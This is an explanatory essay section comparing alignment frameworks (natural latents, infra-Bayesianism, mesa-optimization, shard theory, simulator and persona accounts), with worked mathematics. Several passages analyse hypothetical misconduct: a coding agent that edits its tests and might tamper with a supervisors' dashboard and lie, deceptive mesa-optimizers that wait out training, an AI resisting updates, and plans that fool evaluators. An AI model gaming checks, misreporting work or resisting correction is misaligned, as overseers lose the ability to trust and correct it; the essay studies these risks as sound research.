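Wentworth's and Kosoy's work is less tied to particular machines than the other three frameworks are. Wentworth wants to know when two minds that learn from the same world will have concepts that translate into one another, and Kosoy wants to know how an agent can learn and act well in a world too big for it to model. Both try to answer by proving theorems about learners in general, whether neural networks, brains or something nobody has built. Whether the theorems apply to an actual AI system depends on whether it satisfies their assumptions.

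### Two hypotheses about abstraction

*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review that Erik, Leon and Lawrence showed to Wentworth in draft, splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into two claims that readers often conflated. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, or summaries that leave out most of the detail, as a street map does. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions are functions of redundant or conserved information, which many parts of a system carry at once or which persists over time. Universality could be true even if Wentworth chose the wrong mathematics to describe it, and most minds could ignore the abstractions his mathematics picks out without making the mathematics unsound.

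The argument for universality is that distant parts of the world affect one another only through a few channels. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to know the position of each hair on the cat, because noise swamps the effects of individual hairs before they reach the mouse. It does need to know the cat's position and direction, and so would almost any other animal or machine in the room, whatever its goals.

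As Erik and colleagues reconstruct it, the hypothesis allows systems to learn different things. One system might track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but almost none would track the thermal motion of a single atom in the gear. The hypothesis also requires the set of abstractions to be roughly discrete. If different minds could just as easily track speed plus a tenth of the temperature, or speed plus a fifth of it, there would be endless slightly different concepts and no natural ones. In 2023, Wentworth guessed that the claim covers "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would include both evolved brains and trained networks.

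The evidence was mixed when Erik and colleagues collected it. People often learn a new word from one or two examples, which suggests that they already divide the world much as the speaker does. AlphaZero's network also contained chess concepts that human players use. But Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, could learn different representations of a mathematical task. Wentworth reads the later evidence as favorable, citing a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues of how far modern networks converge on common internal representations.

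### What makes a latent natural

A latent variable is a quantity, such as the bias of a coin, that is not observed directly but that a model uses to explain observations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) state two conditions that make a latent variable Λ natural over observations X₁ and X₂.

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). To someone who knows Λ, seeing X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
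- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0. Here H(Λ | X₁) is the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains about Λ after one has seen X₁, so either observation alone nearly fixes Λ.

Mediation requires Λ to include everything the two observations have in common, and redundancy excludes anything that only one of them reveals. Their example from physics is a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Measuring any moderately large chunk of the gas gives its temperature very precisely, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing more about a distant chunk, so temperature is a natural latent over the chunks.

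Now suppose a coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, and it is flipped in two batches of 1,000. For someone who knows the bias, the first batch doesn't help predict the second, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias closely. The standard error of an estimate from 1,000 flips is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. If the first batch has 620 heads and the second has 607, the two estimates are 62% and 60.7%. The exact order of heads and tails in the first batch can't be recovered from the second, so a latent that included it would fail the redundancy condition.

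The batches have to be large because a single flip reveals very little about the bias, even though the bias would still explain everything two single flips have in common. Natural latents don't always exist, and Wentworth and Lorell show when they do in the exact case. It must be possible to compute some quantity from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone with the same answer, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent given that quantity.

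### What Wentworth and Lorell prove

The main theorem concerns two latents. Suppose that Λ satisfies mediation and that some other variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy. Then Λ determines Λ′.

The exact version has a short proof. By redundancy, one can compute Λ′ from either observation, so Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is fixed, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies, so Λ determines Λ′.

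Real latents satisfy the conditions only roughly, and a theorem that failed at the slightest error would be useless for them. Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure each error in bits. The mediation error, ε_med, is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and one that satisfies mediation exactly. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the entropy left over after seeing one observation. For two observations,

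H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2 × ε_red.

The exact bias of a coin has endless decimal places, so no finite batch of flips can determine it exactly, and its entropy in bits has no upper limit. The worked example in *Natural Latents* uses a coarser Λ′, the median of the first batch, meaning whichever of heads or tails came up more often. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the two batches will almost always have the same median. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time gives more tails than heads in about a quarter of batches. Averaged over all possible biases, the uncertainty about the first batch's median after seeing only the second batch is 0.058 bits. Since mediation is exact, by the theorem the bias determines that median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

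The bound gets worse as the number of observations grows. It is poor for 1,000 rolls of a die treated as separate observations, but much better when the rolls are grouped into two sets of 500.

The theorem about translation follows from this. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. Without knowing which latent Bob uses, Alice wants to be sure that hers is a function of his, so that anyone who knows his could work out hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this if and only if her latent is natural.

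If Alice's latent is natural, it satisfies redundancy, and since Bob's satisfies mediation, his determines hers. Conversely, if Bob's latent must determine Alice's whichever mediating latent he chooses, hers must satisfy redundancy. He could choose X₁ itself, since once he knows X₁ nothing about it is left to explain, or he could choose X₂, so her latent must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

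The theorem covers what agents can translate, and it assumes that they already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into observations. It doesn't prove the universality hypothesis, because it doesn't show that learning produces natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that learning does produce them. A natural latent holds the least information that still explains what the observations share, so a system that can pass only a little information between its parts would tend to use one. It also holds the most information that survives the loss of any one observation, which would suit a system with unreliable inputs.

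### From shared concepts to aligned systems

People usually care about abstractions, such as family and status, rather than particular arrangements of atoms. Erik and colleagues give this as the basic reason for studying abstraction, because without a theory of it, one can't state precisely what a person or a network cares about. A mathematical definition might also help interpretability researchers find abstractions inside a network. If universality is true, they can expect many of those abstractions to be ones that people already have. Wentworth and Lorell have the same use in mind when they ask what properties an AI's internal concepts would need for people to translate them faithfully.

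*Natural Latents* contains no procedure for finding a natural latent inside a trained network and no experiment on one. It says that the equivalence of natural latents makes translation possible in principle, but that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. It's also unclear how many of the concepts people would want an AI to respect are natural in this sense. Temperature qualifies because any chunk of gas reveals it, but it is hard to name two separate observations that would each nearly settle whether a decision was fair.

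Even a perfect translation would not ensure that a network pursued the intended objective. Hubinger and colleagues' deceptive network has an accurate model of the objective its trainers intended but pursues something else. An engineer who found the concept of human welfare in a network would still have to make the network act on it.

### An agent smaller than its world

In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, Alice and Bob each have one definite probability distribution over their observations. Kosoy doubts that an agent could have such a distribution for a world that includes the agent. She explained on AXRP that an agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must all be simpler than the agent.

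Two players in a game run into the same difficulty. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe Alice and Bob each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some known class. A strategy that learns to do well against every member of the class may not be a member itself. If Alice plays a strategy from the class, Bob's strategy for learning to respond well to it may be one that Alice had ruled out.

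Ordinary Bayesian updating can go badly wrong here. Suppose a Bayesian considers only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 60% of the time, but the actual coin is fair. After a few hundred flips, the Bayesian will be almost certain that it is the 60% coin, because the flips fit 60% better than 30%. Adding a fair coin to the list of hypotheses solves this problem, but nobody can add a complete description of the world.

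Kosoy's solution is to let a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Her second interview on the AXRP podcast, episode 14 (2022), returns to an example in which an agent sees one bit, a 0 or a 1, every day. The agent may have a good hypothesis about the even-numbered days and no idea about the odd ones. A Bayesian hypothesis would have to assign probabilities to the odd days anyway. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all distributions that fit what the agent believes about the even days, whatever they imply about the odd ones.

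### Worst-case expected value

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define an imprecise belief as a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that if two distributions are in the set, every weighted average of them is too. The agent values a reward f under the belief Ψ by its worst-case expectation,

E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], taken over the distributions μ in Ψ,

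and chooses the action for which this number is highest. Economists knew this rule long before, and Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preferences in 1989.

Suppose an agent believes only that a coin's probability of heads lies from 0.3 to 0.6, and it values each bet by its worst-case expected payoff. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.3, and a bet that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.4, because the probability of tails could be as low as 0.4. If the agent puts half its stake on each side, it gets 0.5 however the coin lands. No other split does better, so the agent hedges. An agent with a single probability for heads would never strictly prefer to hedge, because it would value the split at the average of the two bets, which can't be higher than both.

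When discussing the odd-numbered days, the AXRP interviewer asked why one shouldn't average over the set and return to a single distribution. One of Kosoy's answers was that it is unclear how to define such an average in an infinite-dimensional space. In the coin example, averaging would also leave the agent unprotected if the coin favors heads. If the agent treats every probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.6 as equally likely, the average is 0.45, and it will bet everything on tails.

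Worst-case reasoning can mean giving up reward. In the workshop paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. They tested it on a choice between two slot-machine arms, one giving a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the better arm also occasionally makes the agent lose 1,000 points. The agent treated both the safe and risky worlds as possible without assigning them probabilities.

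| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 |

Regret here is how much worse an agent does than one that knew which world it was in and followed the best policy. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster without needing to know how common risky worlds were, but a Bayesian agent with the right estimate did just as well in the dangerous setting and far better in the safe one. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage therefore depends on how likely designers are to get such estimates badly wrong.

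### Keeping to the plan after new information

An agent that reasons from worst cases can make a plan and then abandon it when it learns something the plan already accounted for. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions (the economist Daniel Ellsberg made urns like this famous in 1961). Someone draws a ball, and if it is green, the agent gets 1 point. Otherwise the agent is told only that the ball isn't green, and it gets 1 point if it then bets correctly on red or blue.

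The probability of blue, p, could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of green is 2/3 − p. Before the draw, the plan to bet on blue wins if the ball is blue or green, which has probability 2/3 whatever p is. The plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or green, which has probability 1 − p and could be as low as 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on blue.

The agent then learns that the ball isn't green. If it applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set and ignores the green case, the lowest probability of red is 1/3 and the lowest probability of blue is 0. It then switches to red, even though its original plan already accounted for learning this.

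Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by keeping track of the expected reward from cases that an observation rules out. Each distribution in the set carries this reward as an extra number b, called the offset. In the urn, b is 2/3 − p. After the news, a bet on blue is worth p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3, and a bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − p), which is 1/3 at worst. Both values are the same as before the draw, so the agent still bets on blue.

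Aryal and colleagues write the general rule as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here μ is a probability distribution over complete histories, λ is its weight, and g is the reward for a complete history. L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest. The first part of the pair keeps the histories that are still possible, and the second adds the expected reward from the histories ruled out to the offset. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. Aryal and colleagues tested this on four problems, and their agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

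An infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs after an observation depend on what it wants and on what it would have received had things gone differently, whereas a Bayesian agent can form its beliefs before deciding what it wants. The dependence arises because g appears in the update rule.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a standard puzzle in decision theory about an agent whose choice someone has predicted. In Aryal and colleagues' version, the agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1. A predictor has already put $10 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box, but agents that take both usually find it empty.

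An infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies, and its hypotheses can describe a world that responds to the policy. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* does this with a "law", which assigns each policy a set of possible histories with their weights. Kosoy and Appel's original sequence used a device called Nirvana. They put two worlds in the agent's set, one where the predictor expected one box and one where it expected two, and gave the agent an infinite reward in any world where its action proved the prediction wrong. If the agent takes one box, it gets $10 in the first world and an infinite reward in the second, so the worst case is $10. If it takes both, the worst case is $1, so it takes one box. The worst case is never the world with the false prediction, so the agent behaves as though the predictor were always right.

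If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 10(1 − α) + 1. These are equal at α = 0.55. Aryal and colleagues' agent took one box above that accuracy and both below it. They had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and the experiment confirms only that their program does the calculation correctly.

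Evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about what the predictor did, also recommends taking one box. The two approaches give different answers in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor flips a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid on tails. An evidential reasoner who has seen tails refuses, since paying would only lose $100. An infra-Bayesian agent pays, because it follows the plan that looked best before the flip, and that plan is worth $4,950 on average. The summary of Kosoy and Appel's sequence, *Infra-Bayesianism*, presents this as an implementation of updateless decision theory, under which an agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. On AXRP, Kosoy went further, saying that infra-Bayesianism "basically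 solves all the paradoxes" of this kind. People who think it is irrational to pay after seeing tails will not count that as a solution.

### The theorems of 2025 and 2026

The recent results are about learning. In the simplest setting, the robust bandit, a learner picks one of several arms in each of T rounds. Each hypothesis gives a set of distributions for every arm, and one hypothesis is true, but the learner doesn't know which. In each round an adversary draws the outcome from any distribution that the true hypothesis allows. Let V* be the best worst-case reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. The learner's regret is

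R_T = T × V* − (the learner's expected total reward).

If the true hypothesis were the coin with a probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.6, V* would be 0.5, and someone who knew this range could count on an average of at least 5,000 points in 10,000 rounds. A learner with a regret of √T, here 100, would get at least 4,900 on average without knowing the range at the start. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per round shrinks toward zero.

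Appel and Kosoy proved bounds of this kind, up to logarithmic factors, for two families of problems. For robust linear bandits, where linear equations link each hypothesis to the distributions it allows, they improved an earlier bound of Kosoy's so that it grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class rather than the square of the dimension. For robust reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length, their bound is H√(S³AT), where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so over a million episodes the factor that depends on T falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

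Their learner has to estimate what each arm will do, and for finite hypothesis classes it uses a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's current odds whenever they conflict with the hypothesis. Total wealth stays constant, so the odds can't stray for long from what the true hypothesis allows, or its bettor would end up with more than all the money. Another bettor profits whenever the market predicts too much reward. Appel and Kosoy explain why this bettor is needed with an example in which, under the true hypothesis, an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7. If the arm actually gives 0.8 and the market predicts 0.9, the prediction fits the hypothesis but is still too optimistic.

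In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) proved a related result for learners that may predict several answers at once. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the lowest possible number of mistakes over N rounds is always constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors.

None of the algorithms in Appel and Kosoy's paper is fast enough for large problems. Kosoy and Pathak addressed this in October 2026 by finding a special case in which a learner gets regret of about √T in polynomial time. In this case, the arms and the outcomes both form Euclidean balls, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations about the average outcome.

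The learner keeps a region, shaped like a stretched ball, of combinations of arm and outcome that it treats as possible. It picks the arm that looks best given this region and plays it repeatedly. While the average outcome stays close to the region, the learner loses little. When the average drifts far enough outside, the learner enlarges the region to include it and picks again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the region's size, so there can be only about log T of them. The stopping rule limits the regret from each stretch of play to about √T, so total regret is also about √T, up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that they first had a bound of T^(2/3) and that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved the bound after they gave the model their notes.

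Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast algorithm for it. One such change is to let the outcomes form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball. This is a serious restriction because probabilities over a finite list of outcomes naturally form a simplex. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard.

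### From regret bounds to aligned systems

Kosoy and Pathak regard alignment as fundamentally a learning problem. They picture a world with many agents, some of them AIs trying to act in their users' interests, where every agent has only partial information about the others' goals and behavior. To learn what its users want and act on it, such an AI needs a learning method that runs in a reasonable amount of time and whose guarantees hold even when the list of hypotheses is incomplete. They call their result a "small step in that direction".

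The theorems assume that the learner already knows how to calculate its reward from its action and the outcome. For an AI that is supposed to do what people intend, that reward function is a large part of what it would have to learn. Another theorem would have to show that an agent with low regret in this sense also comes to pursue its users' goals when nobody has written those goals down. The theorems also deal with settings where the learner can recover from a bad choice, because each round of a bandit and each episode in Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement learning starts afresh. An AI that acts in the world may make mistakes that nobody can reverse.

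The learner's list must also include a true hypothesis. This assumption is far weaker than the Bayesian one because the hypothesis can be vague. But someone has to choose a list with at least one hypothesis that is both true and informative enough to be useful, since a hypothesis that allows everything is always true but guarantees almost nothing.

These learners also differ from the networks that companies build. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles problems with a finite list of outcomes and no changing state, and they leave open how to scale it to large hypothesis classes or neural networks. Companies don't program their systems to minimize worst-case regret over sets of distributions. Someone would have to build a capable system based on infra-Bayesianism, or show that gradient descent produces something close to one, before anyone could use a regret bound to predict what such a network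 will do.

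## Do the five frameworks compete or answer different questions?

Two theories can contradict each other only if they make claims about the same thing. Kosoy's theorems are about learners that nobody has built at scale, while janus wrote about a model that OpenAI had already released. Whether the five frameworks compete therefore depends on what each one is about, what it assumes, and what evidence would count against it.

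### Four points of comparison

| Framework | What it is about | Describes or prescribes | Main assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa-optimization | A trained network that searches, and the training that selects it | Describes | Training on hard, varied tasks favors networks that search for ways to achieve an objective | Highly capable agents with no such search inside them |
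| Shard theory | The learning process and the values it builds | Describes, with advice on training | Reward shapes many influences on action, each tied to certain situations | Agents that end up with the same single goal however much their reward histories differ |
| Simulator theory | A network that predicts text, and the characters in the text | Describes | Training scores only the accuracy of predictions | A purely pretrained model that pursues one goal whatever the prompt |
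| Natural abstractions | The concepts that learners form | Describes | Distant parts of the world affect one another through only a few channels | Capable learners that predict the same data equally well using concepts that don't translate |
| Infra-Bayesianism | An ideal agent | Prescribes | At least one hypothesis on the agent's list is true, however vague | No observation of a network, though a proof that useful guarantees always cost too much computation would make it far less useful |

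Most of the evidence in the last column would be hard to collect, because researchers would have to understand a network's internals well enough to say what they don't contain. The table also doesn't show that two of the frameworks overlap. Hubinger and colleagues ask what objective a mesa-optimizer would have, while Pope and Turner ask what a trained system will value, without assuming that the system is an optimizer, so their answers can conflict.

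All the founders hope to advise engineers eventually, but only infra-Bayesianism sets a standard that a network can fail to meet without disproving the framework.

### A coding agent that edits its tests

Suppose a company trains a coding agent with reinforcement learning. Each task comes with a set of tests, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if they all pass. In some tasks the agent can edit the test files, and it learns to change a failing test instead of fixing the program. The company doesn't notice, and then has the agent move a customer's records to a new database. This job has no tests, but the agent can edit the dashboard its supervisors use to check whether the records arrived intact. Will it alter the dashboard?

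The founding texts predate coding agents of this kind, so what follows is inferred from the frameworks, and their authors never recorded these predictions.

In terms of mesa-optimization, the editing began as a failure of outer alignment. The programmers wanted working software but rewarded passing tests, and the agent did what earned the reward. Its behavior in the new job depends on the objective it acquired. If its objective is for supervisors to see a success, it may alter the dashboard. If its objective is for test files to pass, altering the dashboard would not help. If it has a long-term goal and expects further training, it may move the records properly and wait. Mesa-optimization implies that the agent will pursue its objective competently, even by methods it never used in training, but does not specify which objective it has.

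A shard theorist would look at the agent's history. Reward strengthened editing in situations where a test had failed and the file was editable. The database job has little in common with those situations, so the editing shard may stay inactive. If the training had included many kinds of check, such as style checkers and speed reports, the agent might have learned to tamper with whatever kept it from finishing a task, and the dashboard would be at risk. Tampering should become rarer as situations become less like those in training. Nobody can calculate how quickly, because shard theory has no measure of how similar two situations are for a network.

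Simulator theory originally covered models that had only been pretrained. Its closest successor for assistants is *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), in which Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that later training mainly refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the model learned to simulate. To predict the effect of training on a response, they suggest asking what sort of character would respond that way to that input, and expecting the Assistant to become more like that character. Someone who secretly rewrites tests is probably dishonest in other ways, so this agent might well alter the dashboard and lie about it. The prediction changes if the training instructions allowed editing the tests. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and for playing a bully in a school play.

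Natural abstractions concern what the agent knows. If either of two large batches of tests would show whether a program works, then whether it works is close to a natural latent over the batches. An agent that predicts test results well probably has something like that concept. Researchers might then be able to find the concept inside the network and see that the agent represents a program as broken while reporting that it passes. But an agent can have the concept without caring whether the program works, so we can't conclude anything about the dashboard from this.

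Infra-Bayesianism doesn't describe this agent, but we can ask what an infra-Bayesian agent with the same reward would have done in training. Suppose an honest fix passes the tests with a probability somewhere from 0.5 to 0.9, and editing the tests works with probability 0.6 because the system sometimes restores the files. The infra-Bayesian agent judges each option by its worst case, which is 0.5 for the honest fix, so it edits the tests. A Bayesian agent that gives the honest fix a 0.7 chance of passing repairs the program. With other numbers both agents would edit the tests, so caution under uncertainty doesn't protect against a reward that measures the wrong thing.

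One experiment could therefore test mesa-optimization, shard theory and the persona account. Researchers could vary how closely the new job resembles the training tasks and whether the training instructions permitted editing, then measure how often the agent tampers and whether it lies about unrelated matters. If tampering declined steadily as the job became less like the training tasks, that would favor shard theory. If the agent also lied about unrelated matters, that would favor the persona account. If it tampered effectively in an unfamiliar setting, by a method it had never practiced, that would be evidence for a single objective. An agent might show some of all three patterns.

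### One objective or many

Shard theory and mesa-optimization conflict over whether a capable network will end up with a single explicit objective. Turner criticized the expectation that it will in an essay that CHAI announced in January 2023, arguing that the split between inner and outer alignment turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. He objected to a two-step plan, taken from an interview with Paul Christiano, to write down what people want as an objective and then build a system that pursues only that objective.

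Turner's objection to the first step starts with an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. To help it choose a plan, the designers score each one, for example by how many diamonds an expert would expect it to produce. An AI that fully adopts this objective cares about the expert's verdict rather than diamonds. It values a plan that fools the expert as much as one that works, and a very capable AI will look for plans that fool the expert. Turner is 95% confident that every such objective has flaws of this kind. He adds that, after years of effort, researchers have no objective that is safe to maximize, even for the task of copying one strawberry and then stopping.

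The plan also assumes that the training signal has to express the goal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the goal. Turner's essay compares the loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. He therefore thinks the reward given late in training may hardly matter. By then a very capable AI could prevent any update it didn't want, so engineers should concentrate on the early and middle stages, when its values are still forming.

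His argument against the second step draws on how human values form. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not maximizing the output of his brain's reward system, or even seeking the things that usually trigger it. Past rewards produced his loyalty, but the loyalty isn't directed at reward. That makes it an inner alignment failure by the usual definition, and Turner and Pope argue that all human values arose from such failures. Trying to eliminate inner alignment failures excludes the only process known to have produced human values.

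Turner estimates that this evidence is worth about one bit, a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. Someone who thought inner alignment was equally likely to be a good or a bad way to give an AI human values would then put the chance that it is a good way at one in three. That is a small shift for an argument he makes so forcefully, and it depends on shard theory being right about people.

### The case for keeping the split

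Turner imagines a defender of the split who objects that engineers have far more control over a reward function than over the values a network learns. The defender also complains that Turner dwells on failed attempts to write safe objectives and ignores how hard it is to understand gradient descent well enough to shape values on purpose. Turner concedes that a precise theory of how training shapes values probably won't arrive in time. He said he would become more pessimistic if the chisel view hadn't led to a verified empirical insight within about a year.

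Two of the people he was arguing with held weaker views than the two-step plan suggests. Christiano told him that reward only has to correlate with what people want well enough, in the situations the agent can reach, that the agent can't predict where the two differ. Hubinger had already written that the biggest mistake in the terminology was the assumption that the way to get an aligned model is to find an aligned loss function and a model that optimizes it.

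Hubinger also gave Turner a looser definition in private, under which a model rewarded for getting gold coins should come to care about gold coins. Turner then wrote a dialogue between them, which Hubinger called a reasonable representation of his view. In it, a person watches an AI through a window and presses a button when it reaches a coin. A convincing video could fool this person, but that doesn't ruin the plan, because nobody wants the AI to maximize button presses. Turner thought this was compatible with some versions of shard theory. They still disagreed about how to train the AI in practice, since Hubinger expected trainers to need more reward data to rule out an AI that also likes silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception.

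A later reviewer of the essay accepted that objectives are hard to make safe and that loss functions shape networks without fixing their goals, but drew the opposite conclusion from Turner's. The reviewer argued that if the training signal doesn't determine what an AI comes to value, engineers have even less control than they thought. This is a serious difficulty for Turner, because he avoids having to specify a target, which nobody can do, by relying on a process that nobody can steer. His best answer is that an AI with many values doesn't need all of them to be right, because it can serve several at once, as a shopper can buy bananas and apples on the same trip. But he accepts that if the AI cares about people too weakly, they get nothing.

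Hubinger still uses the split between outer and inner alignment. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of getting models to behave well for the right reasons, so that they keep doing so where nobody can check. These definitions don't commit anyone to the two-step plan, and most of Turner's objections don't apply to them. *The alignment problems* (2023) objects that the split is too vague for solving both halves to amount to solving the whole problem, and that objection still has some force.

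Even when they agree on terminology, Hubinger and Turner disagree about what training will do to networks. Hubinger expects that enough reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as running a company, will probably produce coherent agents with long-term goals. Turner was 80% confident that it is very hard to train an agent that ends up maximizing only a commonly discussed quantity such as diamonds, happy people or reward. He allows that an agent made of shards might eventually maximize a utility function, but he expects the function to include odd terms, much as a person might care about how often they joke with friends. Training agents on long tasks could show which of them is closer to the truth.

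### Frameworks that fit together

Simulator theory and mesa-optimization are easier to combine. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) begin *Conditioning Predictive Models* by listing what a pretrained language model might be. It could be a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator with a repertoire of people, an agent pursuing a proxy such as grammatical sentences, or a deceptive agent seeking power. They concentrate on the possibility that it is a predictive model of the world and work out how to use one safely.

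They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process in which events lead people to write, their writing reaches the internet, and engineers collect and filter it. A prompt serves as words the camera has recorded, and the model infers what kind of world would have produced them. The inference can run backward in time. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. A prompt can only supply observations, so a user can condition the model on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there.

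This creates a danger that doesn't depend on the model having any goals. If a user asks for a brilliant piece of future research, the model may assign a high probability to an AI having written it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in some future year people write 90% of research papers and AIs write 10%, and that one human paper in 1,000 is as good as the prompt describes, compared with one AI paper in 10. The weights are 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 for a human author and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for an AI, so the model assigns a probability of about 92% to an AI author. It then predicts what that AI would write, and the AI might be malign. Hubinger and colleagues recommend choosing prompts that make a human author more likely.

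The predictive picture assumes that the model chooses each output as the best prediction available, without steering the text toward something easier to predict later. Mesa-optimization is one way this assumption could fail. Hubinger and his co-authors thought prediction posed the easiest inner alignment problem they knew of, because the objective is so simple. They were less sure that the predictive picture would still hold after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

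In a 2025 essay, Hubinger lowered his estimate of the chance that scaling up pretraining would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% at the start of 2024 to 1–5%, because much larger models have remained predictors. He thinks that a small amount of reinforcement learning mostly brings out a persona the model already has, and that companies were still largely at this stage. His greatest worry, which he put at 20–25% in 2024, is still that a lot of training on long tasks would produce an agent with goals of its own. Simulator theory and mesa-optimization thus describe models at different points in training, and the conflict is over how much training it takes to get from one to the other.

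Natural abstractions and shard theory could fit together in a similar way. In his essay, Turner imagines a precise theory of training that would let engineers predict when a pretrained network is likely to contain a concept of diamonds, and which further tasks would tie its decisions to that concept. Wentworth's work bears on the first prediction and shard theory on the second.

### A theory of ideal agents

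Infra-Bayesianism and shard theory don't share a subject in this way. Kosoy can prove that a learner has low regret against an adversary, and Turner can be right that trained networks have a jumble of values, but neither is evidence for or against the other. The two theories would bear on each other if someone claimed that training pushes networks toward the ideal agent infra-Bayesianism describes. Alignment researchers have argued something similar about expected utility, citing coherence theorems, which are meant to show that a sensible agent acts as if it maximized a utility function. Turner replies that the theorems don't specify what the utility function is about. The equivalent claim for infra-Bayesianism would be that capable networks learn to guard against the worst case when they can't assign probabilities. Researchers could test that claim, but the infra-Bayesian theorems don't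 depend on it.

Theories about different subjects can still compete for researchers' time. In Turner's dialogue, the imagined defender appeals to the large body of work on regret bounds, the kind of result Kosoy proves. Turner answers that this work doesn't seem very helpful for alignment, and he says the same of one of his own theorems about reward. He was discussing reinforcement learning theory in general, but Kosoy would presumably reply that an AI without such guarantees is unsafe to rely on. An experiment on a network couldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about which problem deserves the work.

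### How much of the disagreement is about words

Turner has also argued that the field's vocabulary misleads the people who use it. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), he quotes an old memo about programmers who name part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believe that it understands something. Its advice is to rename that part G0034 and see whether anyone still finds the claim convincing. Turner thinks "reward", "agent", "mesa-objective" and the statement that language models "simulate" are misleading in a similar way. Someone who reads that a network receives a reward, for example, is more likely to believe that it wants one. He estimates that he lost 3,000 hours to these confusions, and thinks that much of the case for AI accident risk depends on them.

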